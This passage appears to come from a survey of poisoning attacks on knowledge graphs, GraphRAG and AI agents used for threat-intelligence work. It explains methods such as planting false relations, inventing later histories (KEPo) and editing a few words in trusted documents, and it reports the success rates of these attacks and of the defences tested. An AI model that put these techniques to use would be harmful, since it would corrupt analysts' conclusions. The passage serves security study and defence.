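|---|---|---|---|
| 21 people, on average | 28.6 | 21.3 | 50% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 33 | 19 | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 46 | 20 | 66% |
| Trained detector | 34 | 50 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 39 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 46 | 87% |

Two general-purpose models did far better than the people, so the texts must have contained clues that the people missed. Much stronger models have since appeared. They might be better judges, but a forger can use them too, and TinyLlama was a very weak writer even in 2025. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would judge text written by another current model.

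The trained detector shows how much such results depend on the test data. Pietrzak and colleagues first used a single classifier, which did very well on texts resembling its training data but labelled all 100 survey texts as generated, apparently because they were shorter. The team then added a second classifier for texts of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The combined detector scored 98.5% on the original kind of text, 88.5% on output from a version of TinyLlama without the security training, and 84% on the survey texts. Even the 84% may be too high, because the team chose the 100-token limit partly by checking which value worked best on those same texts.

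The reported F1 scores for detectors built by two other teams range from 88% to 97%. The teams used different datasets, so the scores do not show which detector is best.

A high detection rate can still leave an operator with mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 incoming reports are machine-written. A detector that performed as it did on the survey texts would catch all 50, but it would also flag 32% of the other 950, or 304 reports, so about six out of seven alarms would be false. With the error rates from the 88.5% test, it would catch about 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 33 of the others.

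More fundamentally, these detectors detect machine-written text, whereas an operator needs to find false claims. They would pass the forum post that attributes server S to Group B if a person had typed it, and they could flag an accurate report that a security company had drafted with a language model. Such a filter would mainly help against an attacker who generates fakes in bulk and doesn't edit them.

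Who wrote a falsehood may still affect how easy it is to spot. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, an earlier paper with almost the same title as the 2025 crowdsourcing study, compared misinformation in general written by people and by language models. It found that the language models' versions can be harder for both people and detectors to recognise. None of the human tests on threat intelligence described here included false reports written by people, so they did not test whether the same is true for security professionals.

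An attacker may only need to get text past software, which may respond to different features from those that persuade a person. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) studied how adversarial text written by language models affects the components of an automated threat-intelligence pipeline.

### Attacks on graphs that a model has learned

Another line of research attacks knowledge-graph embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns from the stored triples for each entity and relation. TransE, an early method, adjusts these numbers so that for a true triple (h, r, t) the vectors roughly satisfy

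h + r ≈ t

The model can then estimate whether a triple missing from the graph is likely to be true by checking how close h + r is to t. The result is a plausibility score, f(h, r, t).

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, looked for ways to change the score of a chosen triple by adding or deleting a small number M of other facts. To make a triple (h, r, t) look less plausible, they first calculated the direction in which to move its subject's vector:

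ε = −s × ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h

Here s is the size of the step, and the derivative gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the minus sign makes the score fall. They then ranked each possible new fact (h, r′, t′) about the same subject by

λ₂ f(h + ε, r′, t′) − λ₃ f(h, r′, t′)

with λ₂ and λ₃ as weights. A fact ranks highly if it would fit the subject better after the move than before it. The attacker adds the M highest-ranked facts, and when the model next trains on the graph, they pull the subject's vector in the desired direction. In the invented case, an attacker could make (Group A, controls, S) look less plausible by adding facts about Group A that never mention S.

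The team tested this on 100 target facts from each of two standard graphs, WN18, which records relations between English words, and FB15k, which contains general facts. They measured how often the correct entity ranked among the model's top ten answers. On WN18, deleting one well-chosen fact per target reduced this rate from 70% to 26% for TransE, and from 72% to 5% for another embedding method, RESCAL. Adding facts worked less well. On WN18, six additions per target reduced TransE's rate to 53%. On FB15k, eight additions reduced it from 49% to 42%, only four points lower than random additions did.

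Someone who can only publish text can add facts but usually cannot delete them, so the weaker results, those for adding facts, are the relevant ones for open sources. FB15k was harder to attack because its entities appear in more facts, so each new fact has less influence on an entity's vector.

Later attacks used the regularities that embedding models learn. Symmetry, for example, means that if one group is allied with another, the second is also allied with the first. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) added facts that made the model more confident in a decoy fact, and therefore less confident in the target fact. Their symmetry-based attacks worked on all four models and both datasets tested.

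### ROAR and threat-hunting queries

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, applied the idea to cyber threat intelligence. They built a graph of about 996,000 facts from public vulnerability records and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Their system answers questions with several conditions, such as how to stop malware that targets a certain program and floods websites with traffic. It turns each question into a vector and returns the entities whose vectors are closest to it.

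Their attack, ROAR, chooses a set of target questions Q* and a wrong answer a* for them. It searches for entity vectors that make the following sum as small as possible:

average of Δ(ψ(q), a*) over q in Q* + λ × average of Δ(ψ(q), a_q) over all other q

Δ is the distance between two vectors, and a_q is the correct answer to q. The first term draws the target questions towards the attacker's answer. The second keeps other questions close to their correct answers so that nobody notices the attack, and λ sets the weight of this second term. ROAR then searches for facts that would produce approximately those vectors. It considers only plausible facts, those whose relation already links entities of the same types in the graph.

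In the main threat-hunting test, the target questions were about flaws in Google Chrome. Before the attack, the attacker's answer was among the top five for 5% of questions about which vulnerability was involved and 4% of those about how to fix it. Planted facts raised these shares to 55% and 59%. Counting top-five answers is a looser criterion than an attack success rate, because the attacker's answer need not come first. For all other questions, the share with the correct answer in the top five fell by no more than two percentage points.

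Xi and colleagues also tested an attack that doesn't change the graph. A malware author adds some behaviour to the program, the analyst includes that behaviour in the question, and the system returns the wrong answer. This worked better than planting facts in the graph, with success rates of 63% and 70%. Combining both methods gave 71% and 72%.

ROAR needs few planted facts for a graph of this size. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), an earlier preprint on the attack, set a limit of 100. In the 2023 experiments, the combined attack came close to its best performance with 50 to 100 planted facts. Planting 200 could make it less effective because the facts interfered with one another.

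The attacker needs to know a good deal about the system. In the main test, the attacker had a copy of 70% of the graph and knew which type of embedding the system used. When the attacker assumed the wrong type, the gain from planted facts dropped from 50 points to 14 for questions about vulnerabilities and from 55 to 22 for questions about fixes. Xi and colleagues describe the attack as transferring between models, which is true mainly of the versions that also manipulate the question.

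Removing the 30% of the graph's facts that fitted their surroundings worst weakened the attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary vulnerability questions with the correct answer in the top five from 100% to 72%.

### Why the results differ for agents that read triples

An agent that queries the stored triples directly does not use these vectors, so planting facts about Group A to shift its vector would not change the agent's answer about who controls S. A single false triple naming Group B as the controller would change it, and the attacker could write that triple without a copy of the graph or knowledge of an embedding model.

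A well-documented entity also loses the protection it would have in an embedding. A hundred true facts about S would make its vector hard to move, but they would not stop the database from returning a false one. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that defences designed for embeddings do not apply to such agents. They also describe ROAR as reducing the accuracy of link prediction (guessing missing facts), although Xi and colleagues used it to attack answers to questions with several conditions.

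ROAR became less effective as questions included more separate conditions. The same may partly hold for direct queries, because a false answer has to match every condition. An attacker who wants Group B to appear in response to a detailed question may therefore have to plant several consistent facts.

The embedding results would matter directly for an agent if one of its tools ranked answers with a trained embedding model. Even then, they would omit a step of the attack, because Xi and colleagues put the planted facts straight into the graph. An attacker who can only publish text must first get the extraction software to produce those facts.

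## Experiments that poison the text from which a graph is built

In tests on GraphRAG, attackers who could only plant or edit source text varied widely in how often they changed the answers they targeted. The highest and lowest success rates both come from one attack, GragPoison. Its inventors reported rates of up to 98%, while another team measured an average of 10.7% in one search mode.

Every false claim in these experiments has to get through extraction, merging and retrieval before it can affect an answer. The same claims work much better on ordinary RAG, which skips the first two steps.

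### Poisoning ordinary RAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model. In the stricter of two settings, the attacker also has no access to the retriever.

A planted text has to meet two conditions: the retriever must select it, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. The retriever scores the similarity between the question Q and each stored text T:

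S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T turn the question and the text into vectors, and Sim measures how close those vectors are. The model receives the k texts with the highest scores. For the second condition, Zou and colleagues look for a text that would make the model give the false answer if it read nothing else. They reason that such a text is also more likely to produce the false answer when the model reads it alongside other texts.

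Each planted text has one part for each condition. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the target question as the first part, because that guarantees a close match. The second part states the false answer as fact. In the paper's example, a genuine text names Sam Altman as head of OpenAI since 2019, and the planted text names Tim Cook as head since 2024. The later date makes the falsehood look like an update, and later attacks developed this technique much further.

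On Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine queries, planting five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Five earlier attacks stayed below 70% on the same data. The paper also tests two other question sets and eight language models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and reports a headline success rate of 90%.

A large collection offers little protection because the model receives only the top k texts. If k is five and the five planted texts rank highest, the model gets no accurate text. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the questions and filtering texts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They found both defences insufficient.

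### Why GraphRAG weakens a simple false claim

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran PoisonedRAG and other attacks on ordinary RAG and on three graph-based systems: GraphRAG, a lighter variant called LightRAG, and HippoRAG 2. GraphRAG and LightRAG can search in two ways. Local search ranks individual entities and relations by their similarity to the question, while global search ranks whole communities by how well their summaries match it. HippoRAG 2 has only one search mode.

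The table shows how often each system gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three datasets. One has questions about stories, one has medical questions, and the third, MuSiQue, has questions that require several facts to answer. KEPo is the team's own attack.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
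| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |

All three attacks did equally well against ordinary RAG. On GraphRAG, PoisonedRAG lost half its success in local search and most of it in global search.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to how extraction changes the planted text. The part that repeats the question contains no complete fact, so it adds nothing useful to the graph. The other part produces a bare claim with few links to existing entities. Such claims tend to form small, disconnected communities that rank low in retrieval. Extraction also removes many prompt injections, because a command to ignore earlier instructions contains no entities or relations to add to the graph.

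Even when a planted claim joins a large community, it is only one of many claims there. In global search, the planted text is tiny compared with the material that each summary condenses, so it has little influence on which communities the system selects.

The false claim about server S would not be isolated, because S is already in the graph, but it would have to compete with (Group A, controls, S). The attacker must still make the false relation prevail over the existing one, and both GragPoison and KEPo address this problem.

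### GragPoison and relations that many questions share

GragPoison exploits the fact that different questions often depend on the same relation. Suppose four analysts query a graph about the invented case. The first asks who controls S, the second asks which group uses Bracken, the third asks who broke into a hospital whose computers contacted S, and the fourth asks which other servers the hospital should block.

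Each answer depends on which group controls S. An agent that accepts the false relation will name Group B in the first three answers. In the fourth it will list Group B's servers, and the hospital will leave Group A's servers unblocked. An attacker using PoisonedRAG at five texts per question would have to write 20 texts to corrupt all four answers. With GragPoison, the attacker would write text about only the one relation, because all four answers rely on it.

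The attacker introduces a false relation that competes with the true one, here between Group B and S, and adds supporting relations that connect it to more of the graph. A narrative then combines these relations in readable text and gives a reason to prefer the false one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports that the most influential element of the narrative was the claim that the false relation is more recent than the true one.

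The attacker does not need to see the graph. Liang and colleagues state in their abstract that GragPoison uses "less than 68%" of the poisoning text that earlier attacks need. The saving may therefore be little more than 32%, though the phrase is easy to misread as 68% less.

The team also tried attaching a credibility label to each entry in the collection as a defence, which lowered GragPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. As He points out, the system can still retrieve a labelled falsehood, and the model can still believe it. An OSINT operator would also have to decide how to label an unknown forum account. A low credibility label would weaken the false post about S, but also any genuine lead from a new account.

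Other teams had much less success with GragPoison than its inventors did. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it did no better than PoisonedRAG in GraphRAG's global search, although it did better in local search. GragPoison's strength depends on groups of questions that share relations, and their datasets may have contained fewer of these. They may also have run a weaker version of the attack.

A more direct comparison by He tested both approaches on the same system, with the same questions and number of planted passages. The system used LightRAG to answer questions about UK building guidance. Its graph had 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations, and a DeepSeek model released in 2026 wrote the answers. With five passages per target, text modelled on PoisonedRAG changed 33 of 150 answers (22%), and text modelled on GragPoison changed 22 (15%). Before the experiment, He had predicted that the graph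 attack, modelled on GragPoison, would do better.

The retrieval condition was easy to meet in He's test, where even a single planted passage per question reached the model every time. Yet five passages changed only 22% of the answers, so in most cases the model received the false value but did not adopt it as the answer. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the correct values. An answer that reported both counted as a failed attack, although it could still mislead an analyst.

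Poisoning reduced accuracy on the questions that the system answered by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points, so a reader would have had little warning from the tone that an answer was wrong.

### Changing a few words in a trusted document

PoisonedRAG and GragPoison both add text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead edits documents that the system already treats as reliable, as someone might edit a Wikipedia article before an agent collects it. One of its attacks is designed to change chosen answers, and another to damage the graph as a whole.

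The targeted attack begins by looking for a place where a small edit will have a large effect. For every community that contains the entity in question, the attacker calculates

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many connections the entity has within the community, and C measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities. L is the length of the community's summary. A high score means the entity is central and the summary is short, so a changed fact about the entity will make up much of what the model reads. Server S could score highly in a small community because it links Bracken to the group that operates it.

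The attacker then collects the source passages for the entity and its direct neighbours, and ranks them by a second score that weights importance in the graph at 0.5, relevance to the question at 0.3 and emotional tone at 0.2. GPT-4o rewrites the highest-ranked passages, changing a fact or the tone while keeping the style.

This procedure conflicts with the paper's description of an attacker who cannot see the graph, because the first score requires the graph's communities and the length of their summaries. An attacker could build a substitute graph from the same public documents, but a different extraction model might group the entities differently. Wen and colleagues do not report how well the attack works with a substitute graph.

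One experiment tested a text-poisoning attack on the novel *The Little Prince* and on two Wikipedia articles, about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. The attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about the novel, 89.5% about the financial crisis and 91.2% about the bubble. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one answer could change the rate by three to five percentage points.

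The paper's summary of its contributions pairs the 93.1% figure with an edit of 48 words out of 94,496, but that was the smallest edit to the novel, and the average was 155 words. Edits to the two Wikipedia articles averaged 325 and 334 words, still only about 0.8% of the text. Rewriting one passage gave a success rate of 55.8%, two gave 81.3%, and three gave 91.2%. Rewriting more than three brought little further gain.

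The general attack weakens the words that show when two passages refer to the same thing, rather than planting a particular answer. Suppose a description of Group A is followed by "It rents server S." If the attacker changes "It" to "An operator", the sentence remains true, but extraction may record an unnamed operator and lose the link to Group A. The attacker generates several small rewrites of each passage and picks the one that changes the extracted entities and relations most while keeping the meaning close to the original. The attacker doesn't need access to the graph.

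Wen and colleagues changed 60 words (0.045%) of a 134,072-word Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 words of *The Little Prince*. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems. All these accuracies are multiples of five, which is consistent with a set of 20 questions. If so, GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10.

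The damage to the graph is harder to interpret. GraphRAG extracted 379 relations from the original war article, and only about 105 of them remained after the edits, a loss of more than four relations for every word changed. Language models do not always extract the same relations twice, so some of the missing relations might also have disappeared if the team had rebuilt the graph from the unedited article, a comparison they do not report. The synonym test suggests that rebuilding alone does not explain the fall in accuracy, because the software had to rebuild the graph in that test too.

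LogicPoison also alters a graph's connections instead of planting a false statement. Such attacks would suit someone with a different aim from the forger in the invented case. Group A might not care whom analysts blame for S, as long as they cannot trace the server to the group. Breaking a link would achieve that without leaving a false claim for anyone to check.

Filters that look for suspicious text had almost no success against the edits by Wen and colleagues, who tried a perplexity filter and a language model that labelled passages as clean or poisoned. For the general attack, they also compared the meaning of the original and edited passages. The best result came from a language model that found 12% of the passages altered in the targeted attack, but only 14% of the passages it flagged had been altered.

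The edits read naturally, so a perplexity filter unsurprisingly missed them. Even the comparison with the original text failed, because it measured overall similarity, which the attack keeps high. An exact word-by-word comparison with a saved copy would expose every edit, but also every honest correction, so someone would have to judge which changes were malicious.

### KEPo and the invented history

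KEPo plants text that states the true fact and then describes a later change. In the invented case, a planted article might correctly report that Group A set up server S, then describe a quarrel within Group A and a sale of the server to Group B this month. The older reports don't contradict this, because Group A did control S when they appeared. The true relation also connects the false one to well-documented parts of the graph.

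The attacker must be able to question the system and publish text that it will index, but does not need to see its database or model. They first ask the target question and take a fact and a date from the answer. A language model then invents an event with a later date and a chain of developments leading up to it. It also invents an earlier stage that makes the true fact look like one step in a longer process. Invented sources and background make the text seem more authoritative.

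Chen and colleagues justify the design with conditional perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text Y is given a text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p(Y | X) is the probability that a language model assigns to Y given X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. They argue that a false claim is very unlikely on its own but very likely after a history that leads up to it, so the combined text has a lower perplexity.

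Part of this reduction comes only from the added length. Suppose a false sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which gives a perplexity of 10. If a 20-token history placed before it also has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and makes the false sentence certain to follow, the full text is exactly as improbable as the sentence alone. Its perplexity still falls to 10^(20/40), or about 3.2, because the formula spreads the same improbability over twice as many tokens. Chen and colleagues also assume that the history is more probable than the bare claim. Their derivation therefore shows why the text may score as smoother on a perplexity filter, but doesn't establish that a model will treat the claim as true.

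Their experiments give better evidence that the history matters. On the story dataset with LightRAG, the full KEPo attack succeeded on 50.7% of questions in global search and 63.3% in local search. Without the two invented chains of events, the rates dropped to 29.3% and 36.6%. PoisonedRAG reached 28.8% and 36.8% under the same conditions, so KEPo had almost no advantage without the history.

The success rates for GraphRAG in the earlier table, 31.7% in global search and 72.2% in local search, include some questions that the system answered wrongly before the attack. For the questions it had answered correctly, the rates were 27.1% and 63.1%. KEPo's success rate on MuSiQue in global search was only 10.3%. Linking the planted texts for several questions into one larger false community raised the global and local averages by only about one percentage point.

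On the story dataset, the attack's success rate rose quickly as texts grew to about 100 words, and hardly at all beyond 120. GPT-4o wrote the most effective texts, but on LightRAG, texts by Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, usually came within ten percentage points of GPT-4o's success rate. Changing the model that answered the questions also made little difference.

Chen and colleagues tested three defences against KEPo on GraphRAG's global search. They reworded the questions, instructed the model to disregard commands in retrieved text, and scanned that text for suspicious patterns such as commands. None lowered KEPo's success rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. This is a weak test of what defenders could do, because the last two defences mainly target prompt injection and KEPo's texts contain no commands. A more relevant defence would require a second, independent source before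 accepting that a server had changed owners, but the team did not test one.

False updates can also have effects that a success rate doesn't measure. In a small study of three cases, he planted invented amendments to the building guidance. All 18 answers repeated the false notice of an amendment, but many still gave the correct value and were scored as correct. The equivalent for server S would be an answer that names Group A but adds that Group B has reportedly taken over, and an analyst might well act on that addition.

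### How far the results reach in OSINT

PoisonedRAG's results on graph-based systems depend heavily on the test:

| Test | System | Source text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | GraphRAG | three documents, each attacked separately | 70.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | GraphRAG, local search | three datasets | 40.1% |
| He | LightRAG | UK building guidance | 22.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | GraphRAG, global search | three datasets | 10.7% |

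Wen and colleagues describe a system that answers from community summaries, much like global search, yet their attack success rate is more than six times what Chen and colleagues found for global search. Wen's graphs were small, with 104 entities for *The Little Prince*, so a planted claim had little to compete with. Wen's and Chen's teams both had a language model judge whether an attack had worked, whereas He checked for specific values. The answering model in He's study was also newer, but with so many differences, the lower rate there does not show that newer models resist poisoning better.

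General benchmarks cannot yet settle such disagreements. According to He, the broadest benchmarks of RAG security leave out graph-based systems, and studies of poisoning differ in their scoring rules, collections, retrievers and treatment of refusals. If one team counts a refusal as a failed attack and another excludes it, they can report different attack success rates for the same system.

These experiments use benchmark questions with known answers, and the source text stays fixed apart from the attack. Threat intelligence has no answer key, and many of its facts expire. Servers change operators and groups change names, so a claim that Group B has taken over server S is ordinary. That should make KEPo's approach more convincing in OSINT than it was on medical questions. Open sources also contain false and conflicting claims before any attack, at a rate that nobody has reliably measured.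 How this affects poisoning is uncertain. A planted claim would stand out less, but a system designed to handle conflicting sources might also require more support before accepting one.

PoisonedRAG and KEPo assume that the attacker knows the target question in advance. Both use its wording, and KEPo also uses the system's answer to it. An outsider usually cannot query a private OSINT system, but threat analysts ask predictable questions, and anyone investigating S has to mention its address. The attacker can also find the accepted answer in published reports. The assumption is therefore realistic for questions about a particular server or piece of malware, but less so for a broad question that an agent formulates halfway through an investigation.

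**Collection.** Every experiment begins with the false text already in the collection. If an OSINT agent picked up a third of an attacker's posts, KEPo's 72% success rate in local search would fall to about 24% of attempts. The chance of collection depends on the type of source. GragPoison and KEPo only require the attacker to post new text, which anyone can do on an open forum. The attacks by Wen and colleagues require permission to edit a document that the agent already reads. Wikis and some shared code repositories allow this, but an outsider cannot normally edit a security company's report. On a wiki, though, another editor may reverse the change before the agent visits. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

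The assumption of **few competing sources** varies most between OSINT tasks. A newly discovered server may appear in only one report, which five planted posts would easily outnumber, whereas a famous group has years of coverage from many organisations. He cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which success declined as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. Yet Zou and colleagues reached 97% success with millions of texts. The total size of the collection probably matters less than the number of accurate texts that answer the same question.

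The low rates for global search apply only to agents that read community summaries. If an OSINT agent queries stored triples directly, a planted claim only has to get through extraction and merging. None of these four papers measured how often a planted claim becomes a stored triple that such a query would return.

Removing the effects of poisoned text is also harder than in ordinary RAG. In a test by He, a filter withheld the text of any document missing from an approved list. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases, through descriptions of entities and relations that LightRAG had written while building the graph. These descriptions didn't record which document they came from. Planted text reached the model in the same way, so an operator who discovered the false post about S and blocked it could still receive answers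 based on it.

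## Experiments that change a stored graph or an agent's memory

An attacker who can write to the graph database bypasses extraction, merging and ranking, so the attack depends on whether the agent accepts what its query returns. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested this on nine language models in *Oracle Poisoning*, and the models accepted the planted facts in almost every answer to a direct question. In other experiments from 2026, the attacker had only an ordinary user account or control of one tool result, and the agent's own memory software stored the false content.

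### Sound reasoning from false facts

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues define the attack formally. A graph G = (V, E, P) has nodes V, edges E and properties P. An agent A queries it through a tool protocol T and reaches the conclusion A(T(G)). The attacker changes the graph to

G′ = (V ∪ V_p, E ∪ E_p, P′)

where V_p and E_p are planted nodes and edges and P′ includes altered properties. The attack succeeds if A(T(G′)) ≠ A(T(G)) and the agent's reasoning about G′ is internally consistent.

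In the invented case, an agent that reads (Group B, controls, S) and concludes that Group B uses Bracken has made no logical mistake, so a reviewer who checked only its reasoning would find nothing wrong. The notation covers additions and alterations, but the attacker in the paper can also delete nodes and edges. Deletion would help the forger, because without (Group A, controls, S), Group B is the only answer in the graph.

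The team considers a system potentially vulnerable when five conditions hold together. Its agents query a structured store, and an attacker can write to that store, usually because the agents' tools share one set of database credentials. Individual entries have no provenance, the agents treat query results as true, and nothing checks the entries against an authoritative source.

OSINT graphs differ from code graphs on two of these conditions. Many OSINT designs do record where each item came from, although an attacker with write access might forge that record. However, no authoritative register lists who operates criminal servers, whereas anyone can check whether a function exists by looking at the source code.

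### Six scenarios on a code graph

The target was a company's production graph of its software, with about 42 million nodes. The team had permission to attack it and designed six scenarios. Several concern SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands through a program's input.

| Scenario | Change to the graph | What the agent concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Fake package | 3 nodes added | The attacker's package is the latest version |
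| Hidden dependency | 3 nodes added | A malicious library is a legitimate indirect dependency |
| Invented safety check | 3 nodes added | The code is protected against SQL injection |
| Rerouted monitoring data | 4 nodes added | The company is monitoring its security events |
| Vulnerable code samples | 6 nodes added | These are established patterns to copy |
| Altered property | 1 existing node changed | Developers have fixed the SQL injection flaw |

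The team ran the five node-adding scenarios on the production graph and then deleted all 19 added nodes, which had made up 0.000045% of the graph. They tested the altered property separately and left the company's real records unchanged.

For the invented safety check, the researchers planted a chain of three functions, one of which cleaned the input of a request before the request reached the database. Before the attack, the agent found no such chain and said it could not confirm that anything cleaned the input. Afterwards, it traced the chain and judged the risk to be under control. In a follow-up, the agent also searched the company's work records, which did not mention the cleaning function. It kept its conclusion, saying that teams do not track every code change. An OSINT agent could just as easily explain away a lack of supporting reports on the grounds that criminal groups hide their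 servers.

### What 269 acceptances out of 269 can show

The acceptance rates come from a simpler setup than the production graph. The team gave each model a graph-query tool that ignored the query and always returned the same three invented functions. They told the model to use the graph and asked whether a particular function was protected against SQL injection, requesting a yes or no with a brief justification. They ran this test 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One run timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Repeating the test with a live database instead of the fixed reply gave consistent results.

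The 269 include six answers that the raters first labelled "mixed" because Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim but added caveats. Without those six, Sonnet's rate was 24 out of 30 (80%), and the total was 263 out of 269.

A score of 30 out of 30 does not prove that a model always accepts the claim. If its true acceptance rate is p, the chance of 30 acceptances in a row is p³⁰. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance is 2.5%:

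p = 0.025^(1/30) ≈ 0.884

The result is therefore compatible with a model that rejects the claim about one time in nine. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that 269 acceptances would be practically impossible if every model had a true acceptance rate of 90%. However, one of the nine models could still have that rate, since it would accept the claim 30 times out of 30 with a probability of about 4%.

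These intervals also cover only the random variation in a model's answers to one question about one set of planted facts. For other questions, the results of the other scenarios matter more than additional runs of the first. The nine models accepted the claim about the fake package in all 270 runs. Three models accepted the claim about the vulnerable code samples in only 0–20% of runs, because they recognised the code as dangerous regardless of how the graph described it. The claim that Group B controls S has no similar sign that it is false, so it is closer to the scenarios in which the attack worked.

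Acceptance fell sharply when the team asked three models for a general analysis of the function's security. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3% of runs, GPT-5-mini in 7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55%. The models tended to hedge when nobody asked for a verdict, so the lower rates do not mean they had detected the planted data. A hedged description could still lead an analyst to believe that the cleaning function exists.

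The team reports both results but argues, without giving usage data, that direct questions are more common for agents. Both kinds are likely in OSINT. An analyst might ask what is known about S, and the agent might then split this into direct questions, such as who controls S.

### Attacker skill and the form in which data arrives

The team also varied how carefully the attacker made the planted records. The table shows how often three models accepted the claim when it came from the tool, with about 20 runs per cell (30 in the third row).

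| Planted records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible names, but with a flaw such as the wrong file extension | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Correct naming style and a reference to a security standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus invented reviews and security tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper describes these as strict counts that exclude mixed answers, but Sonnet's rate in the third row should then be 80%, as in the main trials. With either figure, acceptance rose steeply once the records followed the graph's conventions, which an insider can learn by querying the graph. There may be even less to imitate in a threat-intelligence graph, since a false row about S can use the same relation and group names as the genuine rows.

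GPT-5.1 rejected the claim in all 30 runs when the data was pasted into the prompt as text, but accepted it in all 30 when a tool returned the data. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected carefully made records as text and accepted them from the tool. A developer who tests an agent by pasting false facts into a prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1's reversal solely to the way the data arrived, but the prompts they publish for the text and tool trials also differ in wording. Not all models accept claims from tools more readily than claims in text. A further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used ten runs for each of 16 combinations of message type, format and instructions, and the model accepted every claim that came in a user's message. Its acceptance rate fell below 100% only when a tool returned plain text instead of JSON,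 a structured data format, and the lowest rate was 40%.

The names of the planted nodes also affected acceptance. The team had put a test label at the start of each name so that they could find and delete the nodes later. They left it out of the main trials and describe it as a minor cue for scepticism, but in their text trials, removing it made the models less likely to accept the claims. Acceptance fell from 13% to zero for GPT-5-mini and, in a survey with 20 runs per condition, from 100% to zero for both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper does not explain why an obvious test label would make a claim more believable.

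Changing a property on an existing node worked even in prompts that gave the data as text. When the prompt showed only the property's current value, all three models tested accepted it in every valid run, including the two that had rejected invented nodes in text form. When the prompt also showed the earlier value, the models accepted the change in 88 of 89 valid runs. The questions included an instruction to judge from the listed properties, which made acceptance more likely. Still, the result suggests the forger might do better by changing the operator field on the existing record for S than by adding a new record.

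### How far the trials apply to OSINT

The main trials differ most from the invented case in that their tool returned no contradictory records. A query about S would also return the true row unless the attacker had deleted or overwritten it. When the team gave agents a second tool that contradicted the graph, acceptance fell to between 0% and 25%, but that tool searched the source code, and there is no equivalent source to search for S.

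The team used public documentation to examine four other code-analysis products and judged that one, Sourcegraph with its Cody assistant, met all five conditions. They did not attack any of the four, and they list threat-intelligence graphs as a subject for future work. They had no human comparison group, so people might accept the same false records just as readily.

All nine models now have successors, and there seems to be no independent replication. The closest tests on later models are of agent memory, where the attacker cannot write to the graph directly.

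### ShadowMerge and conflicting relations

Some agents keep their memory as a graph that several users share. After each conversation, software extracts and merges facts much as it would for a document, and maps similar relation names onto one type. When someone later asks a question, the software retrieves relations around the entities the question mentions. It can therefore retrieve one user's statement as evidence in another user's conversation.

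Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, attack such a memory with a single message from an ordinary account. The attacker cannot see or edit the graph, but has to choose a question that another user is likely to ask and know its accepted answer. The message aims to create a poisoned relation π⁻ that competes with a genuine one, π⁺:

π⁺ = (a, r⁺, v⁺) and π⁻ = (a, r⁻, v⁻)

Both relations concern the same entity a, and the memory software treats their names, r⁺ and r⁻, as equivalent, but their values, v⁺ and v⁻, are contradictory. For the server, the relations could be (S, operated by, Group A) and (S, run by, Group B). The software keeps both without resolving the conflict, so a question about S can retrieve both.

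The attacker first decides which entity in the target question to use, scoring each candidate by

U(a) = S_ext(a) × S_coll(a) × σ(a)

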